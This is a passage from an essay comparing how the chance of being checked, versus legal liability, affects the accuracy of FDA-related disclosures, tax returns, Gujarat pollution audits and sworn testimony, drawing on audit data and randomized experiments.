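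The comparison is still weak evidence that liability increases disclosure, because listed companies also have investors who want news, while a private company may have nobody outside the firm to inform. Even if the law explains the whole difference, listed companies kept two thirds of the letters they received secret. Chahal and colleagues also used a generous standard, counting a vague or partial mention of a reason as disclosure.

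### The FDA begins to publish its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters for drugs it had since approved. In September it released another 89, for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters promptly with trade secrets removed. One stated aim was to make companies give investors a complete account.

In its July announcement, the FDA cited Lurie's study and accused companies of often misrepresenting why it had rejected their drugs. The study found mostly omissions, which supports a narrower charge. Some companies may have gone further. An interviewee in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes one that kept insisting it didn't know why the FDA had rejected its drug.

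Anyone can now compare a press release with the letter it describes. In Becker's model, publishing the letters raises the probability of detection, *p*, and leaves the penalty, *L*, unchanged. If detection matters, press releases about letters sent after September 2025 should be more complete than the ones Lurie studied, even though securities law is the same.

The policy has been too unstable for a clean test, because a company writing a press release in 2026 could not know whether the public would ever see the FDA's letter. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to give companies advance notice and a chance to propose redactions, according to Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026). The FDA stopped publishing new letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July, and then released 14 letters within days, as Fierce Biotech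 reported. In October the FDA still argued, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), that selective disclosure "risks misleading patients and investors alike". By November it appeared to have stopped publishing letters again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. In a post quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he said the reason was the number of staff needed to remove confidential material, not objections from industry.

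### Whether the penalty or the regulator does the work

Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressant trials with reviews written by FDA staff, not with the companies' applications, so their results do not prove that companies are more honest when they write to a regulator. The FDA's account could be more complete even if every company tried to make its application as flattering as the journal articles.

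Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Because the FDA receives the plan before the trial starts, a company can't later hide the trial or pretend it was meant to measure something else. Neither safeguard requires anyone to catch a lie. A company that files plans for seven trials but reports only six will have to explain the missing one, whether or not it faces prosecution.

The FDA can also punish a poor application without proving that anything in it is false or showing scienter. Chahal and colleagues found that the FDA refused to review 98 of 2,475 applications. In about a quarter of the refusal letters, it noted that the company had ignored earlier advice. Four companies insisted on a full review, and the FDA approved none of their drugs. Companies resubmitted 53 of the refused applications, and 38 of those had been approved by the time of the study, but half of the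 approvals came more than about two years after the original submission. Such delays are expensive because a company can't sell its drug until the FDA approves it.

The registry is a useful test of whether fines lead to complete entries, because the government has hardly used them. By 2022, Turner and colleagues report, companies and other research sponsors had accumulated more than $5 billion in uncollected fines. Yet nearly all the entries Riveros and colleagues examined had full figures for serious adverse events, which suggests that the threat of fines isn't the main reason entries are complete. They may be complete because the form asks for those figures and staff at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, check the results before they go online. The hay fever trials support this explanation, since reporting of deaths improved once the form had a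 place for them.

The law still matters, because companies might never have filled in the form without a legal duty. Many ignored that duty when they saw that nobody enforced it. A required form seems to improve the entries companies file, but it can't ensure that they file any.

Registration may also have improved the journals, whose legal position did not change. Turner and colleagues list 30 newer antidepressant trials, eight of them without a registry number. Six of those eight never appeared in a journal. All 22 trials with a number did, although two of them appeared only in the misleading pooled article. Outsiders can notice when the results of a publicly registered trial are missing. The pattern is suggestive at best, because five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone and the unregistered trials were probably older. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad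 publicity over antidepressant research could also have made companies more careful.

Their preferred remedy, Registered Reports, would give journals the same advantage as the FDA. Editors review the plan for a study and decide whether to publish it before anyone knows the results, so a failed trial is as likely to be published as a successful one. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few of the major medical journals had adopted it.

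## Tax returns: one signature, very different error rates

A journal article and an FDA review differ in much more than their legal risk. On a tax return, the legal risk is formally the same for every line. An American signs the return once, under penalty of perjury, and the signature covers wages, bank interest and the profits of a weekend plumbing business. But the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), can check some of these figures much more easily than others. Employers and banks send it records of what they paid, but nobody sends it a record of the cash the plumber's customers paid.

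### How accuracy differs between lines

Risler, Fieman and colleagues estimated for the IRS how much income of each kind Americans fail to report (*Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, 2022).

| What the IRS receives from others | Main kinds of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and the employer withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, but no required withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
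| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Few or no reports | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% |

These percentages measure dollars, not returns. The IRS adds up the differences between what people should have reported and what they did report, then divides by the total they should have reported, counting losses as positive amounts in that total. Suppose one plumber should report $100,000 but reports $60,000, and another should report $20,000 but reports $25,000 by mistake. The net shortfall is $35,000 out of $120,000, or 29%, although both returns are wrong.

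The figure was 4% for interest, 57% for sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business alone) and 64% for farm income. The pattern has lasted, with wages at 1% in every estimate since tax year 2006, and income with few or no reports at 63% for 2008–2010 and 55% for both periods since.

Some lines are less accurate than the outside records would suggest. Taxpayers misreported 13% of taxable Social Security benefits and 12% of unemployment benefits, although government agencies report both. Part of the reason for the Social Security errors may be that the taxable share of benefits depends on a person's other income, so hiding business profits can make this line wrong too.

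*Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts returns instead of dollars. Of 21.5 million taxpayers with sole proprietor income, 28% reported it correctly. About 65% reported too little, by $13,500 on average, and 7.5% reported too much, by $3,500 on average. So roughly 72% reported a wrong figure, though all of them signed under penalty of perjury. Maier found errors in 48% of American newspaper stories. The comparison is unfair to the taxpayers, because an auditor with access to receipts can find more errors than someone reading a newspaper, and a business profit is the sum of many smaller figures.

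### How random audits produce these figures

Most tax audits target returns that look suspicious, so their results would exaggerate the error rate, as fact-checkers' verdicts do. The IRS instead bases its estimates on a random sample, which in this period was about 14,000 returns a year. The income figures come from 2014 and 2015 because the 2016 audits covered only returns that claimed certain tax credits.

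IRS staff first compare each sampled return with records from employers, banks and other payers. They always audit certain lines, typically those that no outside record can confirm. For a complicated return, an agent may visit the taxpayer's business. But if a simple return matches the outside records and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS doesn't contact the taxpayer.

The method is therefore slightly circular for wages, because the IRS judges many of them accurate when they match the employer's report. If an employer and a worker agree to keep some pay off the books, both records will be wrong in the same way. The true error rate for wages may be above 1%, although a great deal of pay would have to be off the books to bring it near 55%.

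Auditors also miss a lot of unreported income. In a 1976 study, the IRS had them work without the outside records, then compared their findings with those records. For every $1.00 of unreported income in the records that auditors had found, they had missed another $2.28. To account for what auditors missed, the IRS for years multiplied the amounts they found without such records, typically by 3.28.

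The IRS now uses *detection controlled estimation*, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed in the late 1980s. The method relies on differences between auditors. Suppose two of them examine similar groups of plumbers, and one finds $10,000 of hidden income per return while the other finds $6,000. If the difference reflects skill, the second auditor missed at least $4,000 per return. The IRS raises its totals to what a hypothetical best auditor would have found.

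This correction nearly doubles the estimate of the income tax that individuals fail to report, from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For sole proprietors it more than doubles it, from $34 billion to $80 billion. According to GAO, IRS officials don't know whether the result is too high or too low. It would be too low if some income escapes even the best auditors, and too high if the auditors who find the most are reporting some errors that aren't real. In a small test on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers mostly identified different problems than the usual auditors did. If the usual auditors all miss these problems, the correction won't account for them.

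The correction adds more for sole proprietors than for most other taxpayers, but a rough calculation suggests that it didn't create much of the gap between the lines. With the correction, sole proprietors leave out $57 of every $100 they should report and declare the other $43. If we shrink the $57 by the same proportion as the tax estimate (from 80 to 34), it becomes about $24. Adding the $43 they declare gives a total of $67, so they would be leaving out 36%, still far above the rate for wages.

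### Lies, mistakes and old data

The audits can't separate lies from mistakes. GAO notes that the IRS lacks the data to do so, and that ignorance, confusion and carelessness could account for a significant part of the total. The 7.5% of sole proprietors who reported too much income were presumably not lying. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, only about another 7.5% would have reported too little by accident, and most of the other underreporters would look deliberate. The accidental share is probably higher, because people can forget a payment they received more easily than they can imagine one they didn't.

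GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, or about 2% to 6% of all tax owed. For tax year 2022, the IRS (2024) projected that people and companies failed to pay $696 billion on time, or about 15% of what they owed. Fraud would then be between 17% and 44% of that unpaid amount. The comparison is rough because GAO also counts tax lost on business deliberately hidden from the government, some of which the IRS leaves out. Even so, much of what is wrong on tax returns is probably not fraud.

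For its 2022 projection, the IRS mostly applied the behavior it had found in the 2014–2016 audits to a larger economy, so the projection would not show a real change in honesty since then. An update covering tax year 2023 was due in fall 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. It had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Later estimates will use less data because the IRS has cut its random sample to about 4,000 returns a year.

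### An experiment with audits and letters in Denmark

The American audits let us compare lines on a return, but they don't change anyone's chance of being caught. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark that did. The tax agency took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, randomly chose half of them for thorough, unannounced audits of the returns they filed in 2007, and did not audit the other half.

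The working paper *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) gives an evasion rate of about 0.3% for income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, and about 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The published article describes these rates as "close to zero" and "substantial". Overall evasion was only about 1.8% of reported income, because third parties reported 95% of all income. These figures are minimums, since the Danish researchers did not correct for evasion that the auditors missed.

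The Danish data also separate the two kinds of income more cleanly than American returns do. The wages line on an American return, for example, includes tips that employers often don't report.

In 2008 the agency randomly chose employees from both halves of the sample and wrote to them before they finished their returns. It told some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half the people in their group. The rest received no letter. The agency fills in figures from third parties before Danish taxpayers get their returns, so the researchers could see what each person changed. Employees who got a letter were more likely to adjust their income upwards, and the effect was stronger when the audit was certain than when the chance was 50%. The letters had a significant effect on self-reported income and none on income reported by third parties.

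People whom the agency had audited earlier also reported more income the next year, again only self-reported income. An audit may teach people the rules as well as frighten them, so this result could partly reflect fewer honest mistakes. The letters are better evidence about fear of detection. Any letter from the tax agency might make people more careful, but the two versions differed in the stated chance of an audit, and the version with the higher chance had the larger effect.

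The agency sent letters only to employees, so the experiment doesn't show how the self-employed, who have the most to hide, would have responded. The researchers also measured what people reported after the letters but not whether it was correct, and a few nervous recipients may have declared more than they owed tax on. In an earlier experiment with about 1,700 taxpayers in Minnesota, the response to threatened audits depended on people's income and opportunities to evade. Those with the highest incomes reported slightly less after the threat, though this could be chance.

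### Why people pay when audits are rare

Economists had long struggled to explain why most people pay their taxes. Kleven and colleagues use a version of Becker's model in which a taxpayer hides an amount *h* from a tax charged at rate *τ* and, if caught, owes the tax plus a penalty of *θ* times the tax. The expected gain is then

*τh* × [1 − *p*(1 + *θ*)]

If the penalty equals the evaded tax (*θ* = 1), cheating pays whenever *p* is below 50%. Tax agencies audit far fewer than half of returns, so the model seems to predict widespread cheating. Many researchers concluded that conscience, patriotism or social norms must keep people honest.

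Kleven and colleagues argue that the share of returns audited is a poor guide to *p*. When an agency routinely matches every return against employers' records, a worker who leaves out half a year's wages is almost certain to be caught, even if no auditor opens the file. If *p* is 1, the expected gain from underreporting is zero even without a penalty, because the taxpayer still pays the tax. A near-certain check can therefore keep a figure accurate even when the legal penalty is small.

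For self-reported income, *p* is low but rises as people hide more. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the penalty equals the evaded tax, and hiding $10,000 carries a 10% risk of detection. The expected gain is $2,400. If hiding $15,000 raises the risk to 30%, the expected gain falls to $1,800. This may be why many people whose income appears in no outside records still report a good part of it.

Conscience may still matter, but the cited evidence for it is weak. In one randomized experiment, appeals to fairness and social norms did not improve compliance. In laboratory tax games, which leave out third-party reporting, people cheat more than real taxpayers do.

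### Whether sole traders are just different people

People who dislike paying tax may choose work that lets them avoid it. This could help explain the gap between 0.3% and 37%, because much self-reported income belongs to the self-employed. Kleven and colleagues checked whether age, gender, marital status, church membership and place of residence were related to evasion. Some were, but they mattered far less than whether a person had self-reported income and how much. None of these traits measures honesty directly, though.

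Comparing both kinds of income on the same person's return is more informative. If character alone determined accuracy, a dishonest employee's reported wages would be as unreliable as their reported income from odd jobs. Among the Danish employees, letters sent at random changed the self-reported figures but not the third-party ones. This fits the idea that people cheat where they can, although the third-party figures were already so accurate that they had almost no room to improve.

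Comparing two kinds of income on the same person's return rules out differences between people, but one kind is also harder to report correctly. A worker copies a wage from a form, while a plumber has to keep receipts and decide which costs count as business expenses. American employers and banks send their figures to the taxpayer as well as to the IRS, and in Denmark the figures are on the return before the taxpayer sees it. Outside records therefore prevent honest mistakes as well as lies, so the gap between 1% and 55% must overstate the effect of fear of detection alone. Tax is also withheld from wages but not from most other income, so even the drop from 6% to 1% isn't purely an effect of third-party reporting.

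The letters avoid this problem because the agency assigned them at random among employees who faced the same rules and penalties. Together with the American figures, they are strong evidence that accuracy depends heavily on the chance of being checked, even when liability stays the same. Whether someone else also reported a number to the IRS is therefore a better guide to its accuracy than the signature, which covers every line of the return. It is harder to say how much the threat of a perjury charge adds, because every return carries it. Without it, sole proprietors might leave out even more than 57%.

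## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who pays the auditor

Employers' records keep wage figures accurate partly because employers usually gain little by helping workers cheat. Auditors have more reason to misreport when the company they are checking chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India.

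Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly audit with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. For the plants in this study, a private audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings. The board can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports and void the auditor's reports for other plants, so these audits are written under legal liability.

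Before the experiment, each plant hired its own auditor, and a plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone more lenient the next year. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were unreliable and only skimmed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

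### The new system

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees whatever the readings were, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit.

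Engineers from independent colleges also rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which plants the engineers would visit. If an auditor invented readings at five plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that engineers would revisit at least one was 67%.

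In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the engineers' reading, scaled it so that pollutants were comparable, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

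### False readings under the old system

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Their readings differed most clearly from the auditors' for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were.

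The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. About 73% of them were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers would have found the same cluster if it had come from plants spending only as much as they had to on cleaning up. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a passing number without measuring, even when the true reading would have made the plant look better.

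Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits, and the auditors' share was 29 percentage points higher. About 44% of readings should therefore have shown a violation, and the auditors hid roughly two thirds of those. The 29-point difference is a share of readings, though it is often quoted as a share of audits. A report typically contained about seven readings.

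Becker's rule helps explain why the threat of losing a license did so little. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. If an honest report loses the team one client and losing its license loses it all 15, then lying is profitable, counting only one year's fees, when the chance of losing the license is below 1 in 15. When nobody rechecks the readings, the chance is probably much lower.

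### More truthful reports from the same auditors

The new system removed most of the false readings. The table gives the share of auditors' readings that were within the limit minus the share of engineers' readings that were. The last row does the same for readings just below the limit.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
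| Within the limit, water pollutants | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Within the limit, air pollutants | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |
| Just below the limit, all pollutants | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |

The first row shows a drop of 81%. Most of the remaining problem was in the water readings. For air, auditors under the new system reported slightly more violations than the engineers found, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

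Plants running their filters only for the audit can't explain much of the 28.8-point gap. They could have done this, because they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, and some of the auditors' low readings might then have been correct on the day. But plants under the new system also knew the audit date, and their gap was only 5.4 points.

In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. The firms held the same licenses and faced the same official penalty for a false report at both kinds of plant.

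About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, although the board could punish this by closing a plant and cutting off its water and electricity. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but the dirtiest plants also had the most reason not to file. The share that filed was similar under both systems, and the results on false readings still held when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that tended not to file.

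### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems, including plants that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the drop, and air pollution did not change significantly. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That wording overstates the evidence for a drop in air pollution.

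The drop also depends partly on a few plants that were extremely dirty under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants also had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits how the board punishes plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% where the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to change, even when its pollution was reported accurately.

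### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the auditors' independence, because the new system changed four things at once for every plant in it: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and how likely a false reading was to be caught. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Auditors reported higher pollution under the new system from the first season, before the bonus began, so the improvement didn't depend on the bonus. When the bonus began, their readings rose another 0.26 standard deviations relative to readings under the old system. Duflo and colleagues attribute this rise to the bonus, but the auditors had also just learned how the formula scored their first-year readings, and that feedback may have made them more careful.

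There is also tentative evidence that rechecks work even when the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. They presumably realized that engineers might recheck those plants too.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues also expect rechecks alone to be weak, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. In theory the parts support each other, but nobody has measured how much worse the system would be without each one.

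### After the experiment

Gujarat's pollution board adopted much of the new system in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price, and software assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether a state government could run such a system on a large scale, since it would have to supervise the inspections and manage the rechecks year after year. Duflo and colleagues similarly worried that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

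The best later evidence comes from a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). Its chapter *Other important issues* describes a review of audit reports on 26 industrial facilities, including power stations and refineries. The air pollution figures in the audit reports did not match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports included an estimate of the total pollution released, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted some units of measurement. The audit reports were also not public, so outsiders could not check them.

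This shows that random assignment does not guarantee accurate reports, but it doesn't show that auditors had gone back to protecting polluters. A failure to convert units looks more like carelessness than corruption, and the chapter doesn't report how large the mismatches were or whether the auditors' figures were usually too low.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules in August 2025 for a national audit system. Auditors are to be assigned at random, and an auditor who falsifies data can be barred permanently. But the rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave the fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest from how auditors are paid.

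If an official's report contradicts an auditor's, the official's report is final. This could work like a recheck, but only if officials visit often enough. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. The new system is also too new to have results. The government chose the National Productivity Council to run it in March 2026, and in late May the council announced that application forms for auditors would be available "soon".

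### Whether the result applies to financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their annual reports. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every audit market, and in every market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor. When Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

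The conflict of interest is probably less damaging in financial audits. Gujarat's regulator barely read the pollution reports, but investors risk money based on a company's accounts and can sue if the accounts are false. A large audit firm also has more to lose than Gujarat's auditors did, and the auditors who took over Arthur Andersen's clients seem to have become stricter even though those clients were paying them. The Chinese studies of audit adjustments suggest that financial auditors do more than report a safe number.

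Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accurate work could charge more. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with a few large firms, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Gujarat's reforms would also be harder to apply to company accounts. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again in a day, but a second auditor might need months to learn a large company's books and could reasonably disagree with the first about an estimate. The PCAOB's inspections are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, and its inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. Duflo and colleagues suggest that randomly assigned financial auditors might need to stay with a company longer than a year.

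Credit ratings are a closer financial comparison. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Bias from payment would produce this pattern, though the two agencies could also differ in other ways.

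Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of local government budgets, but a 2011 reform replaced their choice with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, while the other parts of the reform took effect immediately. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not, which isolates the effect of random assignment better than the Gujarat experiment does.

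Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The study did not measure whether the reports about the towns' budgets were true. The improvement was largest where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors, which suggests that independence mattered. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment could do harm if it replaced a knowledgeable auditor with an independent but less capable one.

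## Sworn testimony and the effect of an oath

In Gujarat, an engineer could check a reading by measuring the chimney again. A court can rarely check testimony this way, because the event is over and often the only record of it is what people remember and are willing to say.

An oath could make witnesses more truthful in two ways. It exposes them to a perjury charge, and it is a promise, which some people will keep even if they could lie without being caught. Neither has an obvious effect on a witness who is sincerely mistaken. In a courtroom the penalty and the promise come together, so we can't tell from trials which one matters, but experiments can separate them.

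### Promises without a penalty

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, an online tax game with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money from a sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid 35% tax on the amount they reported. They could lie without consequence, though they knew the tax would go to the Red Cross. Some took no oath, and the rest made one of 21 promises to be honest.

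Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance (the average share of income that people declared), by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, compliance without an oath was 82.3%. In that group, 31.3% of people lied, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective oath.

If none of the oaths worked, we would expect about one in 21 to look significant by chance, so ten significant results are good evidence that some of them did. The largest effect is probably a little overestimated, because the largest of 21 results is likely to have been raised partly by chance.

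The most effective oath named the exact thing people might lie about, their income from the sorting task. The second most effective stated that misreporting was forbidden. Oaths that appealed to trust between citizens or to the participant's good character had no significant effect. Oaths also worked better just before people reported their income than at the start of the experiment. This evidence suggests that the courtroom oath isn't especially well designed, because it is general and a witness may take it hours before the question that matters.

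The stakes were also tiny. The average participant owed about 31 cents in tax, and together the participants avoided about $930 by lying, which was 14% of the total due. Someone tempted to lie to avoid prison has far more to gain.

### When people know they are lying

*Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an oath works only when people think of what they are doing as lying. In the game, a sender saw the result of a die roll and sent another player a true or false message about it. That player then guessed the number, and both players' pay depended on whether the guess was right. Each of the 240 senders played four versions with different payoffs. In the selfish version, a successful lie paid the sender 21 instead of 20 and the other player 15 instead of 20.

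The researchers asked half of the senders to sign an oath, on their honor, to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Nearly all of them signed. Separately, half of the senders read neutral instructions, and the other half read instructions that called a false message a lie. The table gives the share of messages that were false.

| Instructions | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 34.2% | 30.4% |
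| False messages called lies | 25.4% | 17.1% |

With neutral wording, the difference in lying with and without the oath could easily be due to chance. With explicit wording, the oath cut lying by a third, and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 out of 60 to 32 out of 60. Jacquemet and colleagues summarize the result as a 50% drop in falsehoods, but that figure combines the effects of the oath and the explicit wording.

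Senders who lied under oath after reading the neutral instructions took longer to decide, typically 37 seconds instead of 31. This suggests that they knew they were lying but considered it part of the game. The difference between the two wordings is somewhat uncertain, because the oath also reduced lying with neutral wording in extra sessions where each sender made only one decision.

An oath might do less to prevent an evasive answer that is literally true, like Samuel Bronston's about the Swiss bank accounts, than to prevent an invented alibi. A witness knows that an invented alibi is a lie but may not feel that the evasive answer is one.

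*Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?*, a 2026 paper by Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues, reports an experiment that more closely resembles a courtroom. Participants watched a video and answered questions about it, and some had a financial reason to lie. The oath reduced deception by 39.2%, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 20.1% to 59.5%. It did not impair the performance of participants who told the truth.

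There is less evidence on whether an oath makes people more careful. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (2021) describes a test in which online workers reported coin flips. An oath reduced the share who told big lies by about 27% but had no effect on shirking. If that holds more widely, an oath can stop some people from lying without making them work harder to get the answer right.

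### A promise compared with a fine

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Using Ex-ante Pledges to Reduce Dishonesty and Improve Regulation* describes two experiments that tested a pledge of honesty and the threat of a fine, separately and together. In the first, the pledge reduced cheating by about a third, as did the threat of a fine that would take away everything a cheater had earned. Together they reduced cheating by about 70%. In the second, the pledge alone cut cheating by more than half, and a fine did not significantly weaken its effect.

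Peer and Feldman (2021), in *Honesty pledges for the behaviorally-based regulation of dishonesty*, report that people kept caring about their promise and did not treat the fine as a price for cheating. In a follow-up, *Competing Under Oath*, Montal-Rosenberg, Peer and Feldman (2025) found that pledges also worked when participants were competing with each other for stakes that were high for an experiment.

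It is less clear whether a promise affects the people most likely to lie. The institute's summary reports that the pledge had no significant effect on participants who scored low on a measure of how readily they follow rules, while the fine affected everyone about equally. But in the article itself, Peer and Feldman write that pledges did work on low scorers and on "brazen liars". In the tax games of *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, an oath led people who had been hiding part of their income to report all of it, but did not change the number of chronic liars.

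The promise also has to involve some effort. *Honesty Pledges to reduce Unethical Behavior* reports that pledges are mostly ineffective when they demand little and don't identify the person making them. A witness who stands up in public and gives their name makes a much stronger commitment than someone who ticks a box on a website.

### Signing at the top of a form

The best-known claim about promises and honesty turned out to rest partly on fake data. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. Governments spent time and money applying the idea.

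The same five researchers and two others later tried to repeat the result in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran six studies with 5,794 people in total and found no effect in any of them. They also reported a problem in the original field study, in which an insurance company's customers had stated their cars' mileage. The customers who signed at the bottom had driven about 15,000 miles more than the others before the study began, a difference that random assignment would almost never produce among more than 13,000 people.

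Once the original data were public, outsiders could check them. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, write that someone had fabricated the insurance data and that someone else had tampered with the puzzle experiment. In the puzzle data, they found eight duplicated or out-of-order rows, all strongly favoring the paper's conclusion. Hidden information in the spreadsheet indicated that somebody had moved rows by hand from one experimental group to another. The journal had retracted the paper before they published this analysis.

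Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested only where people signed, not whether signing a declaration makes people more honest. Their result is therefore compatible with the newer experiments on oaths, but it means that moving the signature on a tax return is unlikely to make taxpayers more honest.

### How rarely prosecutors charge perjury

Outside the laboratory, people who lie under oath can go to prison, but the threat is usually remote. EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, says that perjury accounts for less than 1% of prosecutions and that sentences are often lenient. We can't work out from this figure how likely a lying witness is to be charged, because nobody knows how many witnesses lie. The figure would also be low if nearly everyone told the truth.

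Perjury is hard to prove, which suggests that the chance of conviction is small. Prosecutors have to show that the witness did not believe the statement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the oldest federal perjury law is also subject to a traditional "two-witness" rule, so one person's word against the defendant's is not enough for a conviction. In 1970 Congress passed a law that removed some of these problems for testimony in federal courts.

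Under Becker's rule, an unlikely penalty may do little to deter a lie. Suppose a defendant faces ten years in prison, and a false alibi would raise the chance of acquittal by 20 percentage points. On average, the lie saves two years. If the chance of a perjury conviction is 1% and the sentence is the maximum of five years, the expected penalty is about 18 days.

### Dropped drugs after *Mapp v. Ohio*

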